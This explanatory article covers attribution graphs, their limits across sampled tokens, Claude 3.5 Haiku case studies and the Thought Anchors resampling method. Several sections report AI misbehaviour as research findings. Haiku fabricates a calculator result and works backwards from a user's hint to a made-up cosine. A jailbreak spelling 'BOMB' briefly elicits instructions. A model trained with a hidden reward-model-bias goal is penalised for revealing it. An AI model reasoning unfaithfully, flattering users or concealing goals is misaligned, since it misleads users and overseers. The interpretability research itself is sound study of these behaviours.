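# Tracing mechanisms across sampled tokens and long reasoning traces

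## Why a graph of one token loses the causes that run through generated text

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside the network produce that text. Since 2025, one of its main tools has been the attribution graph, a diagram of the internal components that contributed to a single output token for a single input text.

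Many current models write out a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer, and then use what they have written. An attribution graph covers the generation of one token and takes all the earlier text as given, including the model's own. It therefore leaves out any cause that affects the answer by first changing what the model writes. Researchers have tried to recover such causes by several methods, including resampling whole sentences and building a graph for every token. The differences between these methods are hard to understand without knowing how a graph is built and where it stops.

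### How a model produces text

In one forward pass, the network takes in the text so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate routine, the sampler, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The loop repeats with the longer text until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) wrote this loop as a causal model. The text so far determines the probabilities, the probabilities and random noise together determine the next token, and appending that token produces the next text.

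A forward pass first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each position's residual stream is a running list of numbers that starts as the embedding, and each layer adds to it in turn. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. Because attention only reaches backwards, appending a sampled token doesn't change the internal activity at earlier positions.

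An internal event early in a text, such as a representation of Texas becoming active, can affect a much later word in two ways. Attention can carry its effect to later positions. The event can also change the next token's probabilities so that the sampler picks a different token, and the model then generates the rest from a different text. Attribution graphs trace the effect through attention but not through the choice of token.

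### Building the graph

The obvious parts to draw in such a diagram would be the neurons of the MLP layers. Unfortunately a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons is hard to read. The usual remedy is a transcoder, a substitute that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer using units that are easier to interpret. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the standard form. The transcoder takes the MLP's input h and computes a long list of activations

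z = f(W_enc h + b_enc),

from which it reconstructs the MLP's output as

W_dec z + b_dec.

The matrices W and the offsets b come from training, and f is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of z is a feature. Only a few features are active on any token, and ideally each feature responds to one concept. To identify that concept, a researcher looks at the texts on which the feature is most active and at the output tokens it makes more or less likely.

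*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the attribution graph in its present form. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimizes both the squared reconstruction error and a penalty on having many active features. Replacing the original model's MLP layers with these features produces a replacement model.

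The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder, with 10 million features, gave the same most likely next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts, which excluded easy ones where the original was more than 80% confident. Errors at one layer feed into the next and grow. So for each text, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version, the local replacement model, in two steps. First they add back, at every layer and position, the exact difference between the true MLP output and its reconstruction. Then they freeze the attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each position reads from each earlier one) and the denominators used to rescale the residual stream at their values from the original model's run on this text. On this one text, the corrected version reproduces the original's activations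 and outputs exactly.

The freezing matters because it makes the arithmetic linear. With the attention patterns held constant, moving information between positions is just multiplication by fixed numbers, and the transcoder features already stand in for the nonlinear MLP layers. The influence of one feature on another then splits into a plain sum. The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the tokens in the text, the active features, the error terms that make up for faulty reconstruction, and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

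A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is how active the source feature is on this text, and w(s→t) is how much the target's input would rise per unit of that activity. To get w, the method starts at the target and runs one backward pass through the network, the same operation that computes gradients in training, while blocking every gradient that would pass through an MLP layer, an attention pattern or a rescaling denominator. What remains is the sum over all the straight routes from s to t, through attention heads and along the residual stream, that touch no other feature.

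Suppose a source feature has activity 6 and the weight to the target is 0.5, so its edge contributes 3. A second feature contributes −1 and an error term contributes 0.4. The target's input is the sum of its incoming edges, 2.4, and the target becomes active if this is above its threshold. The input to every feature in the graph can be broken down this way, which is why the method appeals to people who want exact accounts rather than estimates. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same construction to a model that takes images as well as text.

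The raw graph is too big to read, with millions of edges even for a short prompt, so an algorithm prunes it. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge, rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one, and collects the results in a matrix N. The sum N + N² + N³ + … then gives the total strength of all paths between any two nodes. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which removes about nine in ten nodes. For one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the default leaves 55 nodes, while a looser threshold leaves 236.

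In a well-known example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, answered "Austin" to a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas fed features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to feed features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also had direct edges from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model never wrote the word "Texas", but the graph could capture the whole chain because every step ran inside one forward pass.

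### What frozen attention and error nodes leave out

The graph is incomplete even within one forward pass, but progress on those gaps does not help close the one at the sampled token.

A graph built with frozen attention patterns shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions an "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. This edge is correct but nearly useless, because it doesn't explain why the model attended to that name and no other. They acknowledge that in many cases this makes the graphs worthless as explanations.

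*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) supplied much of the missing part a few months later. Before normalization, an attention score is a product of the residual streams at two positions, so it can also be written as a sum with one term for each pair of features. In the Aunt Sally case, important terms came from features for names of aunts and uncles at both positions. When the researchers removed that feature at the earlier "Sally", for the relevant attention heads only, the model stopped copying the name and predicted generic aunt names. The drawbacks are that their version uses a different kind of feature and that influence through the MLP layers is no longer linear. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for interpretability tools, has since added a public version of attention tracing from the OpenMOSS group.

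Error nodes are the other big gap. They cannot be interpreted and have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to an error node ends there. How much this matters varies from text to text. On one short prompt that Ameisen and colleagues used while developing the method, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens when the graph used cross-layer features, and only 37% when it used features that each write to a single layer. The rest started at error nodes. On an obfuscated request for malware, which the model refused, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the refusal could not be traced to its source. Transcoders keep improving in this respect. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a variant that allots active features flexibly across layers and modestly raises the share of influence free of error nodes, by 0.04 over a variant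 with a fixed allotment per layer.

A graph can also fully describe the local replacement model and still be wrong about the original, because two models can have matching activations but different mechanisms. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match), but the discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. They treat graphs as hypotheses that must be confirmed by interventions on the original model, which seems right.

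### The cut at the sampled token

In the method's graphs, edges start at feature, embedding and error nodes and end at feature and output nodes. An embedding is therefore a root node, with no edges leading into it. This is right for the words of a user's prompt, since nothing inside the model caused them. But a word that the model wrote two sentences earlier also enters the graph as a root node, even though features inside the model caused it.

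Hanna and Ameisen gave models from the Qwen-3 family the words "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active before the article and helped to produce "an" instead of "a". Setting such features to zero made the correct article less likely in the "an" cases, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases that the models had got wrong. In the graph for the next word, "accountant", the token "an" is a root node. That graph can still include the earlier accountant features, because attention can carry their influence forward to the later position, but it omits the influence they had by helping to produce "an".

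The sampler prevents us from simply drawing the missing edge from the output node for "an" in one graph to the embedding of "an" in the next. Edge weights come from derivatives, which measure how much a target changes when the source changes by a tiny amount, and a discrete draw has no useful derivative. This is easy to see in the formula that Chatzi and colleagues use for the sampler. For each token in the vocabulary, the sampler adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the token's probability, then outputs the token with the highest total. This is equivalent to ordinary sampling, but it puts all the randomness into noise values that one can write down and reuse.

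Suppose that, with the noise drawn, "Texas" has a total of 1.2 and the next-highest token has 0.7. (These numbers are also invented.) A feature that makes "Texas" slightly less probable might lower its total to 1.1 or 0.9, but the sampler still outputs "Texas", so the embedding stays the same. Once the total falls below 0.7, the sampler outputs the other token, and the embedding jumps to that token's embedding. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the switching point, where it does not exist. A backward pass multiplies derivatives along a path, so a single zero makes the whole product zero.

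If the sampled word changed, the model would also write a different text from there on, with active features and attention patterns that a graph of the original text doesn't contain. The graph is exact only for the original text. Averages over many samples are easier to work with because the probability of a token changes smoothly with a feature's activation. Policy-gradient methods from reinforcement learning rely on this smoothness.

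### Direct and total effect: the Texas and Austin example

A simple invented example lets us compute by hand how much goes missing. A model reasons in writing about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it writes "Texas" and, a little later, "Austin". A feature that is active just before "Texas" raises the probability that the model writes "Texas" from 0.4 to 0.9. The probability of "Austin" is 0.95 if "Texas" is in the text and 0.05 otherwise. The feature affects "Austin" only through whether the model writes "Texas".

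With the feature active, the model writes "Austin" with probability

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

Without it, the probability is

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41.

The feature raises the probability of "Austin" by 0.45. But if we compute the attribution graph for "Austin" on the text the model wrote, which includes "Texas", the graph has a strong path from the embedding of "Texas" to the output and no path from the feature to "Austin" through the written word. This is correct if the text is held fixed, because once "Texas" is in the text, the probability of "Austin" is 0.95 whether or not the feature is active.

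The total effect of a feature on a later token is the change in that token's probability when everything in between can respond, including the text, and here it is 0.45. The direct effect is the change when the text in between stays the same, which is zero in this case. An attribution graph describes only the part of the direct effect that does not work by shifting attention.

Direct effects are often not zero. In a variant of the example, later positions also read the feature through attention, and "Austin" after "Texas" has a probability of 0.95 with the feature and 0.85 without it. The overall probability of "Austin" without the feature falls to 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.37, and the total effect is now 0.49. The direct effect, measured on the text containing "Texas", is 0.10. Most of the influence goes through the written word, but a researcher with only the graph would find a real path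 from the feature to the answer and could easily mistake it for the main one, which seems worse than finding nothing.

The same words have a narrower meaning in much of the literature on circuits. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open-source library for building these graphs, uses "direct effect" for a single edge and "total effect" for a feature's influence along all pathways to the output. Both cover only one forward pass on a fixed text, so both count as direct effects under the definitions used here.

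Computing one graph for "Texas" and another for "Austin" suggests the right story, but multiplying them does not give the size of the effect. The first graph shows the feature pushing up "Texas", and the second shows "Texas" pushing up "Austin". Edges into an output node measure contributions to a token's score before it becomes a probability, and neither graph contains the 0.05 chance of "Austin" in texts where the model wrote something other than "Texas". Measuring that chance requires running the model on such texts. If it had been 0.95 there as well, both graphs could look the same, yet the total effect would be zero.

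Probabilities also don't determine whether the feature changed the word in a particular run. Imagine 100 runs of the example, each repeated with the same noise but without the feature. Under the Gumbel rule, 40 contain "Texas" both times, 10 contain another word both times, and 50 contain "Texas" only with the feature. Another sampler with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 could produce 30 runs with "Texas" both times, 60 with "Texas" only when the feature is present, and 10 with "Texas" only when it is absent. The net change is 50 runs under both samplers, so the total effect is the same 0.45, but they can differ on whether the model would have written "Texas" in a given run without the feature.

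Chatzi and colleagues point out more generally that the counterfactual text is not uniquely determined without an assumption about how the noise works. They choose the Gumbel rule because it tends to keep the original token unless the change makes another token relatively more likely. By storing the state of the random number generator, they can replay a generation with one word altered, using almost no extra computation. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) extends this to existing text, in its case student writing, by recovering noise values that would have produced it. This kind of replay does trace an influence from one token to later ones, one run at a time, but it produces another text rather than a graph of features.

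### One graph for every token

The invented example has one cut, but a reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, and each is an output node in its own graph and a root node in every later token's graph.

The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has on average 235 active features per token, so the graph for the last token of a 5,000-token trace would start from about 1.2 million feature nodes. The full graph needs a backward pass for each node, and the table of possible edges between them has more than a trillion entries. Hanna and colleagues warn that the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the text, which slows the computation and makes the table prohibitively large. Their library lets the user cap the number of nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues describe a version for longer prompts that explores only the most influential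 nodes. Neighbouring graphs can also share work, because a new token does not alter activity at earlier tokens. Still, graphs take so much computation that Ameisen and colleagues limited their own evaluation to 260 short prompts, and in November 2026 *Cross-Layer TopK* still counted 100 prompts as a substantial evaluation.

The time people have to read graphs runs out before the computing power to produce them. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture after one or two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm it. At one hour per graph, reading the trace's 5,000 graphs would take about two and a half years of full-time work. Lindsey and colleagues also found that graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An explanation that runs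 through several generated tokens needs a good graph for each one, so every additional token makes a full explanation less likely.

A 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organizations lists extending attribution graphs to thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens as an open question. The reviewers ask whether a few positions would dominate such graphs or the computation would spread over many. If a few dominate, the problem is mainly to find them. *Thought Anchors* (2025) analyzes whole sentences for a related reason, on the argument that they are more coherent than tokens and often coincide with reasoning steps. The graphs are also disconnected. Someone who had all 5,000 graphs, pruned and labelled, would still have 5,000 separate accounts of a single text, with no edge from the probabilities in one graph to the word that is a fixed input to the next. For now a person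 has to make that connection, which is feasible for short responses. Lindsey and colleagues did it for Claude 3.5 Haiku by choosing a few tokens and reading their graphs side by side.

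## Claude 3.5 Haiku: reading a response one graph at a time

That side-by-side reading dates from March 2025, when Lindsey and colleagues published their studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released the previous October. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features for the model. To explain a response of several words, they picked a token that seemed decisive, built its attribution graph by the method of Ameisen and colleagues, and sometimes built more graphs at other tokens. They then tested the resulting explanation on the original model. Even in these short responses, some causes run through text the model itself had written, and the graphs showed these causes in some cases but not in others.

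### Three routes to the digit 8

A written chain of thought doesn't always describe the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two in Haiku's responses to three arithmetic prompts. Haiku wrote the digit 8 at the crucial step of each response, and the researchers built a graph for that digit in each case.

In the easy prompt, the user asks for floor(5 × √0.64), where floor means rounding down to a whole number, and says they got 4 by hand. Haiku wrote that √0.64 is 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4. In the graph, features for 64 and for taking square roots lead to a feature for "the square root of 64 is 8", which promotes "8". This chain of thought is faithful, meaning the written step matches the computation behind it.

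Haiku can't directly compute floor(5 cos(23423)). When asked for it with no suggested answer, the model wrote that a calculator gave −0.8939 for the cosine, and it answered −5. It had no calculator. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, and Haiku seems to have guessed. Lindsey and colleagues don't rule out a computation that their method missed. For instance, Haiku might have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1.

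When the user added that they had got 4 by hand, Haiku used a different method. It first wrote that the cosine lies between −1 and 1, that "Multiplying this by 5" gives a number between −5 and 5, and that floor means rounding down. Then it gave the cosine as roughly 0.8, which multiplied by 5 gives the user's 4. In the graph for "8", features for the user's 4 combine with features for 5 and for dividing by 5 to activate a feature for "4/5 is 0.8", which promotes "8". The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to a cosine that would produce it, but wrote 0.8 as if it were an estimate.

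To test this, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each of the five groups of features in the original model, setting the group to minus five times its normal activity, and measured the probabilities for the digit after "0.". Without interference, "8" had a probability of 67% and the runner-up, "9", had 13%. When any one of the groups was inhibited, "8" was no longer the most likely digit. "4" led in three of the tests, with 80% to 97%, and "9" and "3" each led in one. One might expect "4" to lead if the user's number still reaches the output but the division by 5 fails.

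The inhibition tests cover only the next token. In a simpler test that covered the whole response, the team changed the user's suggested answer to 1, 2 or 3 and had Haiku write its solution again. For the cosine problem, Haiku wrote 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 as the cosine and confirmed the user's number each time. When the suggestion was 3, its answer was correct even though its cosine was wrong. For the square root problem, it kept to 0.8 and answered 4 every time, though with two of the suggestions it oddly remarked that its original calculation was incorrect.

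The model rewrites everything after the changed hint, so this test measures the hint's total effect on the answer but doesn't show which features are involved. The graph shows the features, but only for one digit. We need both the test and the graph to infer that the hint determines the final answer through the 4/5 feature, and we also have to assume that Haiku then multiplied 0.8 by 5 in the ordinary way. That assumption is pretty safe here because the written steps are so simple, but it would be much less safe in a trace with hundreds of steps.

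### The second source of the number 5

The "5" features in the graph for "8" draw on the 5 in the user's formula and the 5 in Haiku's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5". Both are root nodes, so the graph doesn't show why Haiku wrote the phrase.

The published transcripts suggest that this could matter. In all four cosine responses where the user suggested an answer (1, 2, 3 or 4), Haiku mentioned multiplying by 5 before it gave a value for the cosine. When the user suggested no answer, it gave the value first and multiplied afterwards. The suggestion may have changed the order of the steps, putting a 5 in the text where the model could use it to work backwards. If so, the suggestion influenced the digit both through attention and by changing what Haiku wrote beforehand, and the graph for "8" contains only the first influence. The difference may also be chance, since there is only one transcript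 for each version of the prompt.

A graph for the word "Multiplying" might show whether features for the hint promoted it. Sampling many responses with and without the remark would show how often the order changes. One could also delete the phrase and let Haiku continue, although the 5 in the user's formula could still take its place. Lindsey and colleagues didn't report any of these experiments, and didn't need them to show that the model worked backwards.

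They also note that their graphs don't explain why the model attended to the user's suggestion at all. They guess that features related to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, play a part, but the graphs can't confirm this because the method takes the attention patterns as given. Researchers have since studied the influence of hints in longer traces by resampling.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

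The poem study found a cause that acts over many words and still appears in the graph. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line freely and then choosing a last word that rhymed and made sense.

In the graph for "rabbit", features on "it", at the end of the first line, activate features for rhymes with that sound. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the new-line token, before the second line has started. From there, edges lead to features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit". The model therefore represented candidate endings six words in advance.

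The graph can still show this cause because attention can carry the activity at the new-line token directly to the position where the model writes the last word. The words in between, "His hunger was like a starving", are root nodes in the graph, but the path doesn't pass through them. In the cosine response, by contrast, part of the information about 5 came from a phrase that the model had written, and the path for that part can't be traced back past the phrase.

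The plan also affected the words leading up to "rabbit". In a second graph, built for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promote comparison features, which promote "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and let Haiku continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit". So the plan made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line and also led the model to write a line that suits that word. The graph for "rabbit" includes only the first influence.

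Lindsey and colleagues ran the same suppression in two experiments that can be compared. In one, they kept the line fixed up to "starving" and measured the probabilities for the ending. In the other, they let the model write the whole second line 500 times per condition and counted how often each last word appeared.

| Last word | Line fixed, normal | Line fixed, "rabbit" suppressed | Whole line sampled, normal | Whole line sampled, "rabbit" suppressed |
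|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | 81% | 2% | 22% | 2% |
| habit | 19% | 95% | 34% | 26% |

The fixed-line columns show the direct effect of suppressing "rabbit", and the sampled-line columns show the total effect. For "habit" the two differ in sign, so the direct effect alone doesn't reveal the total effect. Few rhyming words fit after "like a starving", so suppressing "rabbit" there makes "habit" five times as likely. When the model can write a different line, "habit" becomes slightly less likely, and the share of lines ending in "it" rises from 34% to 44%. The drop for "habit" is small but probably more than noise at 500 samples.

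Adding a new plan shows the same difference. With the line fixed, the team suppressed both rhymes and strongly activated a feature for "green", and the listed completions ending in "green" added up to 41%. When the model could write the whole line, a weaker version of the same intervention made 73% of lines end in "green", such as "freeing it from the garden's green". A line about a starving animal is hard to end with "green", but a model writing the whole line can more easily write a different one.

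The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the transcoder had no features for the planned words or the model didn't plan. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. In a discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the researchers gave a smaller example left out of the paper. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude begins with "An" because "astronomer" comes next, much as the Qwen models did with "an accountant".

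### A refusal that depended on the model's own words

Lindsey and colleagues came closest to following a cause through generated text in their study of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. The user asked Haiku to join the first letters of four words, which spell "BOMB", and to explain how to make one. Haiku wrote the word and a sentence of instructions, then began a new sentence with "However" and refused. The team built graphs at several points in this response to find out why Haiku refused when it did.

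According to the graph for "BOMB", separate groups of features detect the initials and promote the matching letters. Their outputs never combine into an internal representation of a bomb, so the model had nothing yet to refuse. Once the word was in the text, the model processed it as input and features for bombs became active. But the graphs for the next few words attribute those words mainly to copying, grammar and the request for instructions, and show no strong path towards a refusal.

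The graph for "However" contains features for harmful requests. Their input comes from features for making a bomb, which are active on Haiku's own words "To make a bomb". The model apparently didn't connect the bomb with the request to make one until it had written the two together. Those words are therefore a cause of the refusal, but they are root nodes in the graph for "However", so that graph doesn't explain where they came from. The graphs for "make", "a" and "bomb" show how Haiku came to write them, and the reader has to combine these with the graph for "However" to see the whole path.

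An experiment supported the link between the graphs. The researchers activated a bomb-making feature early, on the word "BOMB", at ten times the strength it had later. Features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating a more general feature for bombs, even very strongly, did not make a refusal the most likely response.

A second experiment showed how easily the graphs can be misread. Features for the start of a new sentence promote "However", so the team set them to zero. With the attention patterns frozen, as they are in the graph, Haiku still refused but skipped "However" and started with "I" (81%). When the attention patterns could change, Haiku continued the instructions, and the next word was "then" with a probability of 98%. The features do promote "However", as the graph shows, but they contributed to the refusal mainly through their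 effect on attention patterns.

### Inhibiting features and sampling what follows

To measure the size of an effect on a whole response, the team inhibited features and then let the model write, because neither a graph nor a change in one token's probability shows this. The clearest example is their study of a model with a hidden goal.

Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others trained a version of Haiku on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score another model's responses during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to responses with certain features, such as recipes with chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers then trained the model directly to write responses that matched some of these biases, and its responses began to match the others too. They also penalized it for mentioning the biases,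 so it did not disclose why it responded this way.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features for this model and found one that represents the reward-model biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. When they gave the model the same questions without the conversation format, the feature was active in only one. Several related features followed a similar pattern.

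One prompt asks for a one-line poem. The model wrote the line and then continued with "And now, a rhyme about this task divine", followed by more verse about the poem. In the graph for "And", the bias features combine with poetry features to activate features for adding a closing note, which promote "And". The team inhibited the bias features at minus ten times their normal activity and sampled what came after the one-line poem. The probability of a "meta" verse fell from about 48% to 12%. The probability of the label that opens the user's next turn rose from 23% to 73%, making it the most likely next token, so the model usually stopped after the poem.

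When asked about top law schools, the same model listed five and then advised the user to call 9-1-1 if they ever witness a crime. The team built the graph for "Remember", the first word of that advice. Bias features and features for law promote words such as "remember", along with features for reporting to the authorities and for encouraging people to vote. The team then sampled 50 continuations from the end of the law-school answer. Without intervention, 42% mentioned calling 9-1-1 and 56% encouraged voting. When the team inhibited the bias features, the figures fell to 6% and 0%.

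These figures measure the features' total effect on the advice, including any effect that passes through the sampled text. The graph for "Remember" can't be used to measure this, because "9-1-1" comes about ten words later. With 50 samples the percentages are rough (the 95% intervals are about 29–56% before and 2–16% after), but the drop is far too large to be chance.

Measuring only the first word would have understated the effect of inhibiting the features. The probability of "Remember" fell from 32% to 8.5%, about a quarter of its old value, while the frequency of the 9-1-1 advice fell to a seventh and the voting advice disappeared. Other opening words can lead to the same advice, and the features may also affect later words through attention. The published experiment doesn't separate the features' effect on the first word from their effect on later words. To do so, one could insert "Remember"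 by hand, keep the features inhibited, and count how often the advice still follows.

A total effect also depends on where the sampling starts. The team reports that the model adds a "meta" verse to its poems about 85% of the time, but only 48% of the time when sampling starts from the end of this one-line poem. Inhibiting features to minus ten times their normal activity is also a harsh intervention, so some of the drop could come from general disruption rather than the loss of the goal. The graphs help to rule this out, because the team used them to predict which features would matter before inhibiting them.

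In the same study, the model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best soup ingredient in one word. Because the answer is a single word, no effect could pass through earlier sampled text. The graph showed a weak path to "Chocolate" from the bias features and stronger paths from ordinary cooking features, which suggests that training had also built the preference in directly. Even so, inhibiting the bias features changed the most likely answer to "Vegetables".

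### Choosing the token to explain

In each of these studies, the researchers first had to choose which token to graph. Lindsey and colleagues list this problem first among the cases where the method fails. Models often reason over whole sentences or paragraphs, and it is often unclear which tokens matter most. The team had also not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens. Their success rate of about a quarter therefore comes from short texts, and the studies they published are selected successes.

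The researchers usually had a good idea of where to look, but few long traces have such an obvious place to start. In the cosine response, the dubious step is the value of the cosine, and the researchers say they went into these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find. For the hidden goal, they chose the first word of the unwanted addition.

The final answer is often a poor choice of token to graph, even though it seems the natural one. Haiku's cosine response ends with "So the answer is 4", but by then the text already contains "floor(4) = 4". The team's list of failures also includes copied words, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. A graph for the last "4" would probably have led back to "floor(4) = 4" and revealed nothing about the invented cosine. The token that explains the answer came several steps earlier.

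In the jailbreak study, Lindsey and colleagues found the important places in the response partly by looking at what else the model could have written. Just after "To make a bomb," it had about a 5% chance of starting a refusal with "I". One word later, about 30% of the completions still avoided giving real instructions. After one more word, the model almost always carried on to the end of the clause or sentence. Comparing these alternatives located the point where the model became committed to its sentence, and it didn't require any features. They could examine the alternatives by hand because there was only one sentence to check.

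## Thought Anchors: measuring a sentence by resampling what follows

A long reasoning trace has too many sentences for anyone to study the alternatives by hand, but a computer can test every sentence. *Thought Anchors*, by Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, measures a sentence's effect by stopping the model just before it, letting the model write a new sentence and finish the trace, and repeating this many times. If the final answers differ from those reached with the original sentence, the sentence mattered. Thought anchors are the few sentences with an outsized effect on the rest of the trace. The measure uses only sampled text, with no features or attribution graphs.

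### Why sentences, and what kinds

Sentences in the traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied average about 29 tokens, so there are about 29 times fewer sentences to test than tokens. A sentence also tends to state a single proposition, so one can judge whether two sentences mean the same thing and sort sentences by their role in the argument, which would make little sense for a token such as "the".

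Thought Anchors sorts sentences into eight types. Problem setup restates the question. Plan generation sets out what to do next, as in "I'll solve this by applying the area formula." Fact retrieval recalls a formula or a detail of the problem, and active computation does the algebra or arithmetic. Uncertainty management covers doubt and backtracking, often in sentences that begin with "Wait". Result consolidation combines intermediate results, self-checking verifies earlier steps, and final answer emission states the answer. Active computation was the most common type, at 33% of sentences, followed by fact retrieval (20%), plan generation (15.5%) and uncertainty management (14%).

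OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the labels, and some of them are debatable. It labeled "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted" as plan generation, though the sentence explains a mistake. The types do correspond to something inside the reasoning model, since a simple classifier could recover them from the model's last-layer activity with an average F1 score of 0.71. (F1 combines missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect.) The classifier may partly be detecting wording typical of each type.

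### Forcing an answer after each sentence

The simplest way to score a sentence is to interrupt the model and make it answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short to see whether the answer changed. Bogdan and colleagues applied this test to single sentences. After each sentence, they appended a phrase that introduces the final answer and sampled 100 answers. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the KL divergence between the answer distributions just before and just after it.

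For two distributions P and Q over the possible answers a, the KL divergence is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)),

where the sum runs over all answers. Suppose a model only ever answers 12, which is right, or 15. (These numbers are invented.) Before a certain sentence, 40% of the forced answers are 12 and 60% are 15. After it, 80% are 12 and 20% are 15. The sentence then scores

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) = −0.28 + 0.66 = 0.38.

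Identical distributions would give zero. The order matters, since swapping P and Q gives 0.33. The score doesn't show the direction of the change, so a sentence that pushed the model from 12 towards 15 could score as high as one that pushed it from 15 towards 12. It therefore helps to look also at the share of correct answers, which Bogdan and colleagues plot for individual traces.

Forced answers measure only what the model can answer at that moment. If a problem requires a calculation that the model always does near the end of its trace, forced answers will be wrong at every earlier point. A good plan in the third sentence will then score close to zero, even if the plan is why the model does the calculation.

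### Letting the model finish

The second measure, resampling importance, deals with this by letting the model write the rest of the trace. For a trace with sentences S_1 to S_M, the method compares two sets of 100 rollouts for each sentence S_i. In the first set, the text stops just before S_i, and the model writes a new sentence T_i and everything after it. In the second, the text includes S_i, and the model writes only what follows. If A′_i stands for the final answers in the first set and A_i for those in the second, then

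resampling importance of S_i = D_KL[p(A′_i) ‖ p(A_i)].

The measured effect of a plan can now include its influence on calculations fifty sentences later. In the terms used earlier, this is a total effect, because all the text after the sentence can change in response to it. The replacement sentences are also on-policy, meaning that the model generates them itself. If a researcher deleted S_i or rewrote it by hand, the model might have to continue from text it would never have produced, and the measurement would mix its reaction to that text with the effect of the sentence.

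Unfortunately, the model often writes much the same sentence again. Suppose that keeping a sentence leads to 12 in 80% of rollouts, and that a sentence with a different meaning leads to 12 in only 40%. At this point in the trace, however, the model writes an equivalent sentence three times out of four. The share of 12s in the first set is then

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7,

and the resampling importance is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.03. The sentence makes a big difference whenever the model writes something else, but its score is close to zero because most of the "replacements" didn't replace anything. (An appendix to *Thought Anchors* suggests that the unfiltered measure may overestimate such sentences. In this calculation it underestimates them.)

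### Counting only replacements with a different meaning

The third measure, counterfactual importance, keeps only the rollouts in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one, written T_i ≉ S_i:

counterfactual importance of S_i = D_KL[p(A′_i | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A_i)].

In the example, the score rises from 0.03 to 0.38.

Bogdan and colleagues used a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to decide whether two sentences differ in meaning. The model turns each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers, and sentences with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median over all pairs of original and replacement sentences in their data, so about half of all replacements count as different.

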